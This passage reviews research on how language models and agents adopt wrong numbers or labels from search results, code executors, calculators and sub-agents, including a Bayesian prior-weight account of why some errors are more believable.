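Yang and colleagues tested whether more capable models behave better by giving 90 of the search questions to four models they class as frontier. They planted only plausible wrong answers and ran each question once with search and once without.

| Model | Questions where the planted answer reached the model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
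| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

A rate of about half is better than the 68.0% average in the main test, though Gemini-3.7-flash did even better on the full set of questions. The sample is too small to rank the four models: the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. A question also counted as known after a single correct reply. Claude Sonnet 5 saw the planted answer on only 54 of the 90 questions, perhaps because it sometimes answered without searching. Across all 90, it gave the planted answer 36% of the time and Grok 4.6 did so 49% of the time, which reverses their order in the table. None of these models faced unrelated or invented answers, so the test can't show how they respond to the size or strangeness of an error.

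Longer tasks gave mixed results. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using a sub-agent's report that contained a false claim, and they adopted the claim 94.7% of the time. They had no access to the documents and did poorly without the report, so they had little basis for rejecting the claim. In another test, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. Accuracy was above 98% when the tools returned correct values, but when both returned plausible wrong values, it fell to 26.2% with a sub-agent and 19.8% with search.

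On arithmetic word problems, by contrast, models adopted wrong values less often than on bare calculations. With errors of up to 100% and no sign reversals, GPT-5.4-nano adopted 27.8% of the wrong values, compared with 77.1% on bare calculations, and Gemma-4-12B adopted 1.7%, compared with 40.7%. The scoring may explain some of this difference. If a model takes a wrong intermediate result and finishes the problem without the tool, its answer is wrong but differs from the value the executor returned, so the run doesn't count as an adoption.

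### The same wrong number, returned or pasted

Yang and colleagues tested whether findings on pasted documents, such as those in *ClashEval*, also apply to tool returns. They gave six models the same kinds of plausible errors as tool returns, as information from the user, and as text under the heading "Context".

| Task | Adopted as a tool return | Adopted from the user | Adopted under a "Context" heading |
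|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code executor | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The form of delivery made little difference for search results and summaries but a large difference for calculations. GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4% of the wrong calculation results when they came from the executor and 1.0% when the user supplied them.

The models solved about 86% of the problems with no help and about 97% when the user pasted in the correct result, so they made some use of correct numbers. They nearly always rejected wrong ones that the user pasted in. With the executor, the same models accepted wrong values on problems where they had shown they could do better.

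It is sensible to trust the executor more, because Python very rarely gets a logarithm wrong and the model wrote the code itself, whereas a number from a user could come from anywhere. But the test changed more than the source of the number. An agent with the executor could run its code again, and would get the same wrong number each time. The instructions may have differed too. With a tool, the prompt read "Use the tool to solve the problem", and without one it read "Solve the problem yourself". The pasted versions of the search task used the no-tool prompt. If the pasted versions of the code task also used it, some of the gap between 40.2% and 1.8% comes from models following the prompt.

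*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports a narrower test that changed only the label. Three models received the same wrong answer to a factual question, marked as coming from a teammate, from a tool, or from no stated source. The label had no detectable effect on how often they gave up a correct answer. The test could have missed a modest effect, because it used about 70 questions and one model changed only three to six answers per condition. The result also agrees with the search row above, which likewise concerns factual questions. No one seems to have run the label test on calculations, where the form of delivery mattered most.

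For facts that a model looks up, experiments with pasted documents are a fair guide to how agents behave, though they may slightly overstate adoption. For calculations, they could be wrong by a factor of twenty. *ClashEval* contained no calculations, so its override rates aren't in doubt, but they can't be used to estimate those of an agent with a code runner. The presentation test also used only plausible errors, so it is still unclear whether adoption falls faster with error size for pasted text than for tool returns.

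### Other agents with plausible errors

In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) ran a smaller experiment on mathematical agents. They gave 31 problems in algebra, calculus, number theory and arithmetic to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and corrupted one tool result per problem, nearly always the first. In one case, the tool evaluated 2*x*² − 2 at *x* = 3 and returned 88/5, or 17.6, instead of 16. In another, it gave only one of the two solutions to a quadratic equation.

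Both models got every graded problem right when the tools returned correct values. When one returned value was corrupted, Haiku's accuracy fell to 72.4% (21 of 29) and Sonnet's to 81.5% (22 of 27). These figures don't show how often the models accepted the wrong value, but even if every failure came from accepting it, the rates would be about 28% for Haiku and 19% for Sonnet.

Both models could have caught these errors, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers followed each first answer with a request to check it. When the researchers only offered a checking tool, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%, largely because the models seldom used it. Recovery was easier here than in the tests by Yang and colleagues, though, because the tool that returned the wrong value did so only once. In 11 of the 55 runs with the compulsory check, the agent repeated the call and received the true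 value.

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) show in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* how much the adoption of wrong values can vary even when the errors are small. Their calculator corrupted 15% of calls at random. For whole numbers, it changed the value by 1 or 2 or swapped two neighbouring digits. It shifted other numbers by 5%. They counted a wrong value as used if it appeared in the final answer, or if it appeared in later steps and the true value didn't.

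On school-level word problems, five models used the wrong value in 10.8% of the cases that the researchers could classify. More than half of those uses came from one model, Llama-3.1-70B. On a chemistry task, the same models used the calculator's wrong value in 63.1% of cases and wrong values from a database of molecular energies in 97%.

Near misses aren't always the easiest errors to accept. On the word problems, the models rarely accepted an answer of 29 instead of 30, presumably because they could work out the right answer with little effort. Three of the five models often reran a faulty calculation on the word problems, but none did so in 278 faulty calculations on the chemistry task, where the numbers were energies such as −46.2465. The two tasks also differ in the kind of error, so the gap between 10.8% and 63.1% isn't purely an effect of difficulty. The gap does match the contrast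 between addition and multiplication in the results of Yang and colleagues.

Among the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each adopted about one in ten wrong calculator values on the word problems in Adeniji and colleagues' test, but about half of the wrong search answers they saw in the frontier test. A model's adoption rate on one task with one tool therefore doesn't carry over to its other work.

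None of these experiments shows how acceptance changes with error size, because each used a single range of errors. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* also used a single range, with corrupted numbers off by 20% to 60%, and mainly measured whether the agent treated the result as a problem.

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) compare kinds of error instead. They gave data-analysis agents either wrong numbers, such as a scaled total or a reversed sign, or wrong meanings, such as a correct sales figure attached to the wrong shop. The more harmful kind depended on the software that ran the agent. In a framework called LangGraph, GPT-5.4-mini completed 32% of tasks with wrong numbers and 79% with wrong meanings. In another framework, smolagents, it completed 62% with wrong numbers and 46% with wrong meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same reversal, with 68% and 96% in LangGraph but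 85% and 71% in smolagents. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 34 tasks with wrong numbers and 24 with wrong meanings. The frameworks also differed in how often the corrupted value reached the agent.

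## Which features of a wrong number make a model reject it?

Most of the experiments so far measured a numerical error by its ratio to the true value, or sorted errors into a small group and a large one. Neither method is based on evidence about how models read numbers. A model receives a number as text, so an extra zero or a stray minus sign might matter more or less than the change it makes to the value. Sun and colleagues compared several features of wrong numbers in their 2024 test with a broken calculator. The models they tested are now old, but few later studies have compared so many features on the same errors.

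### The broken calculator

A program generated 300 equations, each with three whole numbers and two operations chosen from addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as 9 × (20 + 7). The numbers ranged from −20 to 20 in the easy equations, −100 to 100 in the medium ones, and −1,000 to 1,000 in the hard ones.

The five models received a prompt containing the equation, the calculator's result and an instruction to refer to that result. They didn't call the calculator themselves. For (2 + 3) × 5, the broken calculator might give 21 (a changed digit), 205 (a shifted magnitude) or −25 (a flipped sign). Magnitude shifts made results up to about 1,000 times too large or 100 times too small.

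| Model | Best accuracy without a calculator | With a correct calculator | With a broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

The paper's text gives the largest loss as 47%, but GPT-3.5 lost 62.6 percentage points. The prompt caused some of the losses. The best scores without a calculator came from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, usually with worked examples, while the scores with a broken calculator came from a plainer prompt. When the researchers added step-by-step reasoning and worked examples to the broken-calculator prompt, GPT-3.5 got 87% right, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 also matched or beat their best scores without a calculator, but Command-R fell to 11%.

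Sun and colleagues then gave the models the easier task of accepting or rejecting the calculator's result instead of solving the equation. The set contained 300 wrong results and 300 correct ones, so a model that rejected everything would score 50%. With no warning about the tool and no step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 scored 92%, Command-R+ 83%, GPT-3.5 79% and Command-R 62%.

GPT-3.5 scored 79% on the accept-or-reject task, so it must have rejected at least 58% of the wrong results, even if it accepted every correct one. Yet it solved only 23% of the equations when the prompt contained a wrong result. The rejection rates below come from the accept-or-reject task, so they can overstate how often a model would resist the same value in other tasks.

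### Changed characters or numerical distance?

Sun and colleagues plotted the rejection rate against six features separately, including two measures of error size. Rejection rose with the number of changed characters but had no comparably clear relation to the absolute difference between the wrong and correct values. The correlation between these two measures was only 0.49. The researchers took the closer link with changed characters as a sign that models memorize strings of digits instead of doing arithmetic.

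The ratio of the wrong value to the correct one could also explain the rejections. Replacing a digit or flipping a sign changes exactly one character, but a magnitude shift can change more, and each digit it adds or removes changes the value by a factor of about ten. The results with the most changed characters therefore also had the most extreme ratios, and the ratio was not among the six features. Absolute difference is a poor substitute, because an error of 1,000 is huge when the answer is 25 and negligible when the answer is 50 million.

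A better test would separate the size of the error from the number of digits changed. If the true value is 5,000, then 5,001 and 4,999 are equally far away, but 5,001 changes one digit and 4,999 changes all four. The broken calculator could not produce 4,999 because it replaced only one digit at a time.

Evidence from outside tool use favors the ratio, with some role for characters. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They tried to predict the ratings from the number of changed characters and from a distance based on logarithms. Leaving out a tiny constant that handles zero, the second distance is

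$$d(x,y) = 1 - e^{-|\ln x - \ln y|} = 1 - \frac{\min(x,y)}{\max(x,y)}$$

so it depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. On average, the logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, changed characters alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. When the researchers replaced the logarithmic distance with the absolute difference, the combined figure fell to 57%.

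How much each feature explained varied by model. For Llama-3.1-70B, logarithmic distance explained 78% of the variation and changed characters explained 11%. For GPT-4o, they explained 43% and 36%, respectively.

The effect of shared digits also depended on the task. In another test, the model needed a chemical at 785 parts per million and had to choose the closer of two test tubes, one at 685 and one at 791. The first shares more digits with the target, but the second is much closer. On three-digit problems like this, GPT-4o chose the wrong tube 0.02% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 37% of the time. With five digits, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose to 47%. GPT-4o's similarity ratings had depended heavily on shared characters, but it almost ignored them when the question was clearly about a quantity. Rating similarity isn't the same as rejecting an error, but these results make it doubtful that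 character distance drives rejection in stronger models.

### The kind of error and the difficulty of the question

The models in the calculator test differed in which corruption they caught best. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were best at catching flipped signs, GPT-3.5 and Command-R at catching shifted magnitudes, and Command-R+ at catching a wrong last digit. Flipped signs were also the only corruption that didn't sharply lower GPT-4's and Gemini 1.5's accuracy when they had to solve the equation.

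A flipped sign was the easiest error for two of the strongest models to detect, even though it changes only one character and leaves the magnitude the same. Neither measure of distance explains this. In the 2026 code-execution results, agents also adopted small errors with a reversed sign about a quarter as often as small errors with the correct sign.

Most models also caught a wrong last digit more often than a wrong digit elsewhere, possibly because the last digit is easy to check by itself. The ratio predicts the opposite, because changing the last digit changes a number the least.

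Whether a model rejected a wrong number depended on the question as well as the error. Models caught fewer errors when the equation contained larger numbers, and the rejection rate fell sharply for all five models once the true answer passed a million. The size of the numbers is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. Sun and colleagues point out that (1,000 − 998) × 2 is easier than 10 × 11 × 12.

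The researchers also sorted the equations by whether each model could solve them directly, only with step-by-step reasoning or examples, or not at all. Models rejected wrong results more often on equations they could solve easily. But GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Command-R+ also rejected most of the wrong results on equations they couldn't solve. This is possible because rejecting a wrong number takes less work than finding the right one. Someone who can't multiply 731 by −846 in their head still knows the result is negative, so they can reject a positive answer.

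These features overlap, so plotting them separately can't show which one matters. Larger numbers usually produce larger answers, which models are less likely to get right. A random digit change also falls on the last digit half the time in a two-digit answer, but only one time in seven in a seven-digit answer. The sharp fall above a million could therefore come from harder arithmetic, from errors in less noticeable positions, or from both.

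### Wrong totals and wrong labels

The equations in the calculator test had no context, so errors in the results could only be numerical. To compare wrong numbers with wrong meanings, Tao and Yin placed a program between a data-analysis agent and its tools. The program let each tool run normally and then edited the result, leaving the source table unchanged. The tables for the numerical tasks had only 4 to 12 rows, so an agent that suspected an error could easily check the table.

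They use "blind compliance" to mean that an agent adopts the planted answer without pointing out a problem or making a fresh check. They count adoption after a fresh check separately. Their breakdown by type of corruption covers only blind compliance, so the total adoption rates could be higher than the figures in the first column. The figures are averages over three models, each running in three agent frameworks.

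| Corruption | Blind compliance | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| A total, average, rate or count multiplied by a factor | 62% | 50% |
| A correct figure with the wrong label | 55% | 59% |
| Treatment and control groups exchanged | 50% | 59% |
| Wrong entity in a ranking | 37% | 58% |
| Outdated description of the data | 33% | 65% |
| Misleading retrieved evidence | 22% | 69% |
| Meanings of two columns exchanged | 0% | 96% |

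In one example, Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the altered result gave that amount to Store A. The amount itself is unchanged, so the numerical error is zero and a check that the amount is reasonable will pass. Agents blindly accepted wrong labels like this one nearly as often as wrong totals.

The ranking in the table is only approximate, because each corruption had its own small set of tasks and the share of runs in which it reached the agent varied from 68% to 100%. Tao and Yin don't say how much they scaled the totals in these tasks, so the 62% can't be matched to a specific error size. They also planned to report on flipped signs, but left those results out of the breakdown because their program had changed the first number in the output instead of the answer.

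The same paper does give the size of the error for a smaller experiment, in which the planted value was 1.25 or 0.75 times the true one. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 24 questions about public data on penguins, cars and bicycle rentals, and the prompt warned that tool outputs might be inaccurate. Each tool output gave its result three times, once as a number and twice as text in different formats. When the researchers changed all three, the model adopted the wrong value on all 24 questions. When they changed only the number and left the correct text beside it, the model answered 20 of the 24 correctly.

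The errors were the same size in both conditions, so size can't explain the difference. The model resisted the wrong value only when the return contradicted itself. The test covered one model with a fixed first query, but the effect was far larger than that of error size in the code-execution tests. Experiments that leave a copy of the true value in the return will therefore make models look more resistant than they are.

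### Four wrong values for 4,812

Suppose a model asks a calculator for 12 × 400 + 12, which is 4,812, and the calculator returns one of four wrong values. The comma doesn't count as a character.

| Return | Absolute difference | Size of log₁₀ ratio | Changed characters | Corruption | Likelihood that a model rejects it | Certainty of this estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,813 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | Last digit | Low to middling | Low |
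| 4,212 | 600 | 0.06 | 1 | Inner digit | Lowest | Low |
| 48,120 | 43,308 | 1.00 | 1 | Magnitude | Second highest | Moderate |
| −4,812 | 9,624 | Undefined | 1 | Sign | Highest | Fairly high on average |

The number of changed characters can't rank these values, because each is one edit away from 4,812. Absolute difference and the log ratio rank the positive values in the same order. Absolute difference also places −4,812 between 4,212 and 48,120, but the log ratio is undefined for negative values.

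The evidence is strongest that −4,812 is the easiest to reject, because it comes from both the calculator test and the larger code-execution test that Yang and colleagues ran two years later. But this result is an average, and at least one model in the later test often accepted a reversed sign.

A tenfold error such as 48,120 is probably the next easiest for a model to reject. Shifted magnitudes were the easiest errors for two of the five older models, and agents running code adopted large errors less often than small ones. Size helps only modestly, though, because those agents still adopted many of the large errors that kept the right sign.

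The order of the last two is close to a guess. 4,212 is more likely to be accepted than 4,813, because most models in the calculator test were better at catching a wrong last digit than a wrong inner one, and the last digit of this sum is plainly 2. But 4,813 is off by only 0.02%, so by ratio it should be the hardest of the four to catch. If 4,812 were instead the number of customers in a database, neither digit would be easier to check, and the model would probably accept both wrong values.

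All these estimates assume the model doesn't redo the whole sum. A current model can solve 12 × 400 + 12 without help, and if it does so and trusts its own result, it can reject all four values regardless of their size.

### Is one measure of deviation enough?

The log ratio is a sensible single measure when an experiment keeps the question the same and varies only how many times too large the planted value is, as with the drug doses in *ClashEval*. The similarity ratings support it over the absolute difference, and it doesn't depend on the units. The sign needs its own comparison, and so does the position of a wrong digit.

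A single scale works less well for the errors that tools make in business software. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts silent faults in online shopping systems into seven types, and only one, a shift into a neighboring numerical range, clearly lies on a number line. The others include a similar product substituted for the right one, a neighboring category, and a phrase that looks similar but has a different business meaning. The researchers planted six of the types in recorded tasks, and task success fell to roughly half across ten recent models. They left out the seventh type, values that used to be correct, because nothing the agent could see would reveal that they were out of date.

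A model can reject a wrong value without knowing the true one if the value conflicts with something else it has, such as a rule of arithmetic, another figure the tool returned, or a fact in the question. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* gives the example of a fuel level above the tank's capacity. If a 50-litre tank holds 49 litres, a reading of 51 is impossible even though it is only 4% too high. A reading of 25 is off by almost half but looks normal.

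## Why are some wrong values more believable to a given model than others?

A failed check can explain why a model rejects an impossible value, such as more fuel than the tank can hold, but not why it accepts only one of two wrong numbers that are equally far from the truth and pass the same checks. Kawada and Kellis propose an account that covers both cases. Before a tool returns anything, the model already gives some probability to many possible answers. Showing it a value raises that value's probability, and a value that was already fairly probable needs a smaller increase to become the most probable answer. On this account, a near miss is believable largely because the model was already close to giving that answer itself.

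### The law in odds

The *odds* of one answer against another are the ratio of their probabilities. If a model gives 40 a probability of 0.6 and 44 a probability of 0.2, the odds of 44 against 40 are 0.2/0.6, or 1 to 3. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of that ratio, here −1.1. They are zero when the two answers are equally probable, positive when the first is more probable, and negative when it is less probable.

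Log-odds are convenient because they turn Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, into a sum. The new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence would be if the first answer were true than if the second were. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the same sum to model how a language model responds to examples in its prompt.

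Kawada and Kellis add a multiplier to the old log-odds:

final log-odds = (1 + *a*) × prior log-odds + push from the evidence

In symbols, let *q* be the model's probabilities before it sees the value and *p* its probabilities afterward. If *v* is the value shown, *y* the true answer and *φ* the push, then

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = (1+a)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \varphi$$

The multiplier 1 + *a* is the *prior weight*. A consistent Bayesian counts its earlier opinion once, at full strength, so it has *a* = 0 and a prior weight of 1. A model with a weight between 0 and 1 discounts its earlier opinion, and one with a weight of 0 ignores it. A weight above 1 would mean the model exaggerates its earlier opinion.

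### A near miss and a far value

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the true answer, 0.10 to a near miss and 0.0001 to a far value. The prior log-odds against the truth are ln(0.10/0.60) = −1.79 for the near miss and ln(0.0001/0.60) = −8.70 for the far value. A tool then returns one of these wrong values, with a push of 3.

At a prior weight of 1, the final log-odds are −1.79 + 3 = 1.21 for the near miss and −8.70 + 3 = −5.70 for the far value. At a weight of 0.4, they are −0.72 + 3 = 2.28 and −3.48 + 3 = −0.48. The table shows these as odds.

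| Prior weight | Final odds, near miss against truth | Final odds, far value against truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 9.8 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |

If the model picks between the wrong value and the truth in proportion to these odds, at a weight of 1 it adopts the near miss 77% of the time and the far value 0.3% of the time. At a weight of 0.4, it adopts them 91% and 38% of the time. Discounting the prior therefore raises adoption of both wrong values and flattens the deviation curve, reducing the drop from 77 percentage points to 53. At a weight of 0, the curve is flat.

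These numbers are illustrative, and the push is small compared with the averages of 7 to 36 that Kawada and Kellis measured in different models. A push of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100, so a model with a weight of 1 would reject a wrong value only if it started out more than about 1,100 times less probable than the truth. With a weight of 0.4, the value would have to start out more than about 40 million times less probable. A strong push and a low weight could explain why some agents in the tests by Yang and colleagues accepted huge calculation errors almost as often as small ones, but nobody has measured either quantity in those agents.

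A falling deviation curve isn't always a sign of good reasoning, because the right push depends on the errors a tool tends to make. Suppose a calculator is right 99% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 999 other values. It returns 44 with probability 0.99 if the answer is 44, and with probability 0.01/999 if the answer is 40. The first probability is about 99,000 times the second, so a consistent Bayesian would apply a push of ln(99,000), or about 11.5, and the push would be the same for any other wrong value.

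Now suppose that one particular near miss accounts for a tenth of the calculator's errors, and one particular far value for only a millionth. The push becomes 6.9 for the near miss and 18.4 for the far value. With the prior probabilities from the example, the final log-odds are 5.1 and 9.7, so a Bayesian who knew this calculator would find the far value *more* convincing. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) makes the related point that a Bayesian benchmark for a statement of how often a coin lands heads requires a model of the statement's source.

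### Measuring support before the model sees the value

Testing the law requires knowing how probable each wrong value was before the model saw it. Kawada and Kellis gave each model the problem alone and computed the exact probability of a reply such as "Answer: 137" by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This probability is the support for 137. They compared only values with the same number of tokens and did not average over the length of the answer.

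Their main arithmetic problems have two to four operations and answers between 10 and 909. One is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. The wrong values for this problem are:

- 137, 157 and 217, which keep the correct last digit
- 138, 156 and 216, which are almost equally far off but end in a different digit
- 128, a near miss
- 74, the answer to another problem of the same form

Each value appears either in a user's sentence, such as "For reference, my calculator showed 137", or in a tool return from a calculator. The model is instructed to reply with the answer and no working, with any "thinking" mode switched off. The study covers twelve open-weight models (models whose developers publish the internal parameters), nine of which took the arithmetic test.

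To estimate the prior weight, the researchers compared wrong values on the same problem. They calculated each value's log-odds against the truth before and after the model saw it. Suppose one wrong value's log-odds are 5 units lower than another's before the model sees them, but only 2 units lower after it has seen each one. The prior weight is then 2/5, or 0.4.

The estimated weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models. A straight line fitted the points well, as the law requires. On other kinds of problem, including word problems, logic puzzles and physics, the weight ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. It also varied within a single model. Llama-3.3-70B had a weight of 0.64 on arithmetic but 0.17 on logic puzzles.

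### Tool returns weaken the prior

Kawada and Kellis fitted user sentences and tool returns separately, and the weight was lower for tool returns in every model. The last two columns of the table show what prior odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the truth would count as under each weight.

| Model | Weight, user's sentence | Weight, tool return | 1,000 to 1 counts as (user) | 1,000 to 1 counts as (tool) |
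|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.11 | 34 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.65 | 0.35 | 89 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.44 | 355 to 1 | 21 to 1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 63 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 0.42 | 68 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.11 | 8 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 10 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.45 | 0.22 | 22 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
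| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 21 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Gemma-4-E4B is the extreme case, keeping 60% of its prior log-odds when a user stated the value and none when a tool returned it. If the push stayed at 3, the near miss in the worked example would have final odds of 6.9 if a user stated it, and the far value would have final odds of 0.11. If a tool returned them, both would have final odds of 20.

Tool returns have a second advantage besides the lower prior weight. With the wrong value held fixed, presenting it as a tool return multiplied the odds of adoption by about 3 in Qwen3-4B and by more than 100 in Llama-3.1-70B. The tool's name made little difference, but the wording of user messages mattered. All nine models adopted a wrong value less often after "I believe the answer is 137" than after the sentence about a calculator, with a median gap of about 18 percentage points, even though both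 sentences came from the same user and no calculator had run.

This is close to the label test on calculations that was missing from the earlier comparison of tool returns and pasted text. The tool version changes more than the label, though, because it also adds a description of the tool to the instructions and places the value after a tool call. Still, the result agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that agents adopt wrong calculation results far more often from a code executor than from a user. It also suggests an answer to a question their experiment left open, because if models discount their prior more for tool returns, adoption should fall more slowly with error size for a tool return than for the same number in a user's message.

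The tool's advantage reversed for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B in an analysis that combined word problems, logic puzzles and systems of equations.

The law also predicts the effect of a second message that repeats a wrong value. The model should apply its prior weight again, this time to the odds left by the first message. If *a* is −0.6 and each message alone would move the log-odds by 5, the two together should move them by 5 + 5 − (0.6 × 5) = 7, so the second message adds only 2. Kawada and Kellis found this kind of shortfall in all nine models. It was 39% to 71% of the first message's effect, compared with the 47% to 91% the law had predicted. When the second message was an exact repeat of the first tool message, most models largely discounted it. So when an agent reruns faulty code and gets the same wrong number, the second result probably adds little.

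### A model's own typical errors

If support matters, a model should be especially vulnerable to the wrong answers it tends to give on its own. To test this, Kawada and Kellis had each model answer every problem 48 times without a reference value. They used half of the answers to find the model's most common wrong answer, which they call its "attractor", and the other half to measure how common it was, so that no sample was used for both.

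They then showed the model this typical error as if it came from an outside source. For comparison, they showed it two to four other wrong values that it had never given in the 48 samples. These control values matched the typical error in distance from the truth and in whether the last digit was correct, so error size can't explain a difference in adoption.

Gemma-4-31B adopted its own typical error in 65.4% of trials and the matched controls in 6.4%. Both large Llama models adopted their typical errors about 99% of the time and the controls 63% to 66% of the time. All nine models adopted their typical errors more often than the controls, though the difference was only 6 percentage points in Qwen3-4B, which accepted nearly everything.

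These gaps overstate how persuasive the shown value was, because a model that was going to answer 137 anyway still counts as adopting it. This must have happened often, since the typical error had more support than the truth on 77% to 96% of the eligible problems, depending on the model. To isolate the effect of showing the value, we would have to subtract the rate at which each model gives its typical error with no reference.

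The control values avoid most of this difficulty because the models almost never gave them unprompted. Adoption of these values still rose steadily with support in every model, which is better evidence for the law than the striking result for typical errors.

Kawada and Kellis also converted Llama-3.1-8B's internal state into a ranking of possible next tokens. When the prompt contained no reference value, the typical error ranked first on 48.3% of problems and the truth on 13.0%. When the prompt contained the typical error, that error ranked first on 97.7%. Its share of first places rose much more than the truth's fell, as we would expect if evidence mostly raises the rank of the value it contains.

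When the prompt attributed the same number to an unrelated problem, adoption fell from 85.7% to 33.1%, so the model wasn't simply copying the nearest number.

The typical-error result matters most when the tool is another language model. A calculator bug is unlikely to produce the number that the model would have guessed, but a sub-agent with similar training might make the same mistake as the model. Kawada and Kellis point out that tests such as Sun and colleagues' broken calculator can miss this danger because they replace the correct result with an arbitrary wrong one.

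### Checks that cost almost nothing

The last-digit check works for any sum or product of whole numbers, because the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the inputs. In 4 × 28 + 15, the product 4 × 8 ends in 2, and 2 + 5 is 7, so the answer must end in 7. The wrong value 137 therefore passes the check while 138 fails it, even though 137 is almost as far from the correct answer, 127.

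Unlike in multiplication, the last digits of the numbers in an exact division don't always determine the last digit of the answer. Both 12/6 and 42/6 divide a number ending in 2 by 6, but the answers are 2 and 7. Division can therefore serve as a control, because a general preference for round errors such as 10 or 30 should affect products and divisions equally, while a last-digit check should matter only for products. In all nine models, the preference for values with the correct last digit was stronger for products than for divisions.

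Other easy checks use the sign of an answer or the range it must lie in. If two objects exchange heat only with each other, one must gain what the other loses, so the two amounts must add to zero. In one of the physics problems, the true amounts are 50 and −50 joules. The wrong amounts 37.5 and −37.5 pass this check, but 62.5 and −50 fail it.

Each check misses certain errors:

| Check | Rejects | Misses |
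|---|---|---|
| Last digit | Most near misses, such as 128 for 127 | Errors that are multiples of 10, such as 137 |
| Sign | Values on the wrong side of zero | Every error smaller than the answer itself |
| Range | Values too large or too small to be possible | Every wrong value inside the range |

Sign and range checks tend to catch large errors and miss small ones, so they are a second possible explanation for the deviation curve, besides the low support for distant values.

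It is hard to tell whether a model checks the tool's value or already considered values that would fail the check improbable. The wrong values with the correct last digit were roughly 40 to 650 times as probable beforehand as the paired wrong values with an incorrect last digit. If a model's own wrong answers usually end in 7, it might prefer 137 to 138 without checking anything when the tool returns 137.

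To separate the effect of support from that of a correct last digit, Kawada and Kellis compared values with equal support. Llama-3.1-8B showed no extra preference for the correct last digit, so support seems to account for the whole effect in that model. In the two Gemma models, a correct last digit still multiplied the odds of adoption by about 2.6 and 4.1, though errors in measuring support could account for some of this. In the physics and molecular biology problems, some pairs had more support from the model for the value that failed the check. In those pairs, models adopted the value that passed 614 times and the value that failed 422 times, so passing the check can outweigh support, but not reliably. Models also often adopt values that they reject when asked to judge them separately.

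### Is distance a stand-in for support?

Distance from the truth might predict adoption only because models usually give less support to values that are further away. Kawada and Kellis tested this by comparing wrong values at the same distance, in a statistical analysis that also accounted for the last digit, the source of the value and how often the model solved the problem unaided. Support still predicted adoption in every model. In the seven models used for the main fit, a value that was 1,000 times as probable beforehand had odds of adoption about 1.5 to 6 times as high.

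The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how little distance can matter over a short range:

| Error added to the true answer | Last digit | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Correct | 63% |
| 11 | Wrong | 36% |
| 30 | Correct | 58% |
| 29 | Wrong | 28% |

Tripling the error from 10 to 30 lowered adoption by 5 percentage points, but raising it from 10 to 11 lowered adoption by 27. A model that responded mainly to numerical distance would show a larger drop at 30 than at 11.

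The arithmetic errors were small, however, at most 90 in the planned set. The word problems covered a wider range. Kawada and Kellis took these from GSM8K, a collection of school-level problems, and changed the correct answer by 1%, 10%, a factor of 2 or a factor of 10, in both directions. For a correct answer of 71, the wrong values ran from 7 to 710. The models adopted near misses most often and values divided by ten least often. Support also clearly predicted adoption in 11 of the 12 models.

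The log ratio can't explain why dividing by ten was worse than multiplying by ten, since both errors are the same size on that scale. Support could explain it if models gave less probability to the smaller value. A range check could also explain it, since 7 may be smaller than a quantity the problem says is part of the total.

One reason to doubt that distance is only a stand-in for support is that the evidence mainly tests the effect of support. Varying support while holding distance fixed shows that support matters. To show that distance doesn't, we would have to hold support fixed and vary distance over a wide range, but Kawada and Kellis included distance in their analysis only as a control.

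Measured support also leaves part of the effect unexplained. In models that didn't already accept almost everything, the odds of adopting the model's typical error were still about 2 to 4 times the odds of adopting another value with equal measured support.

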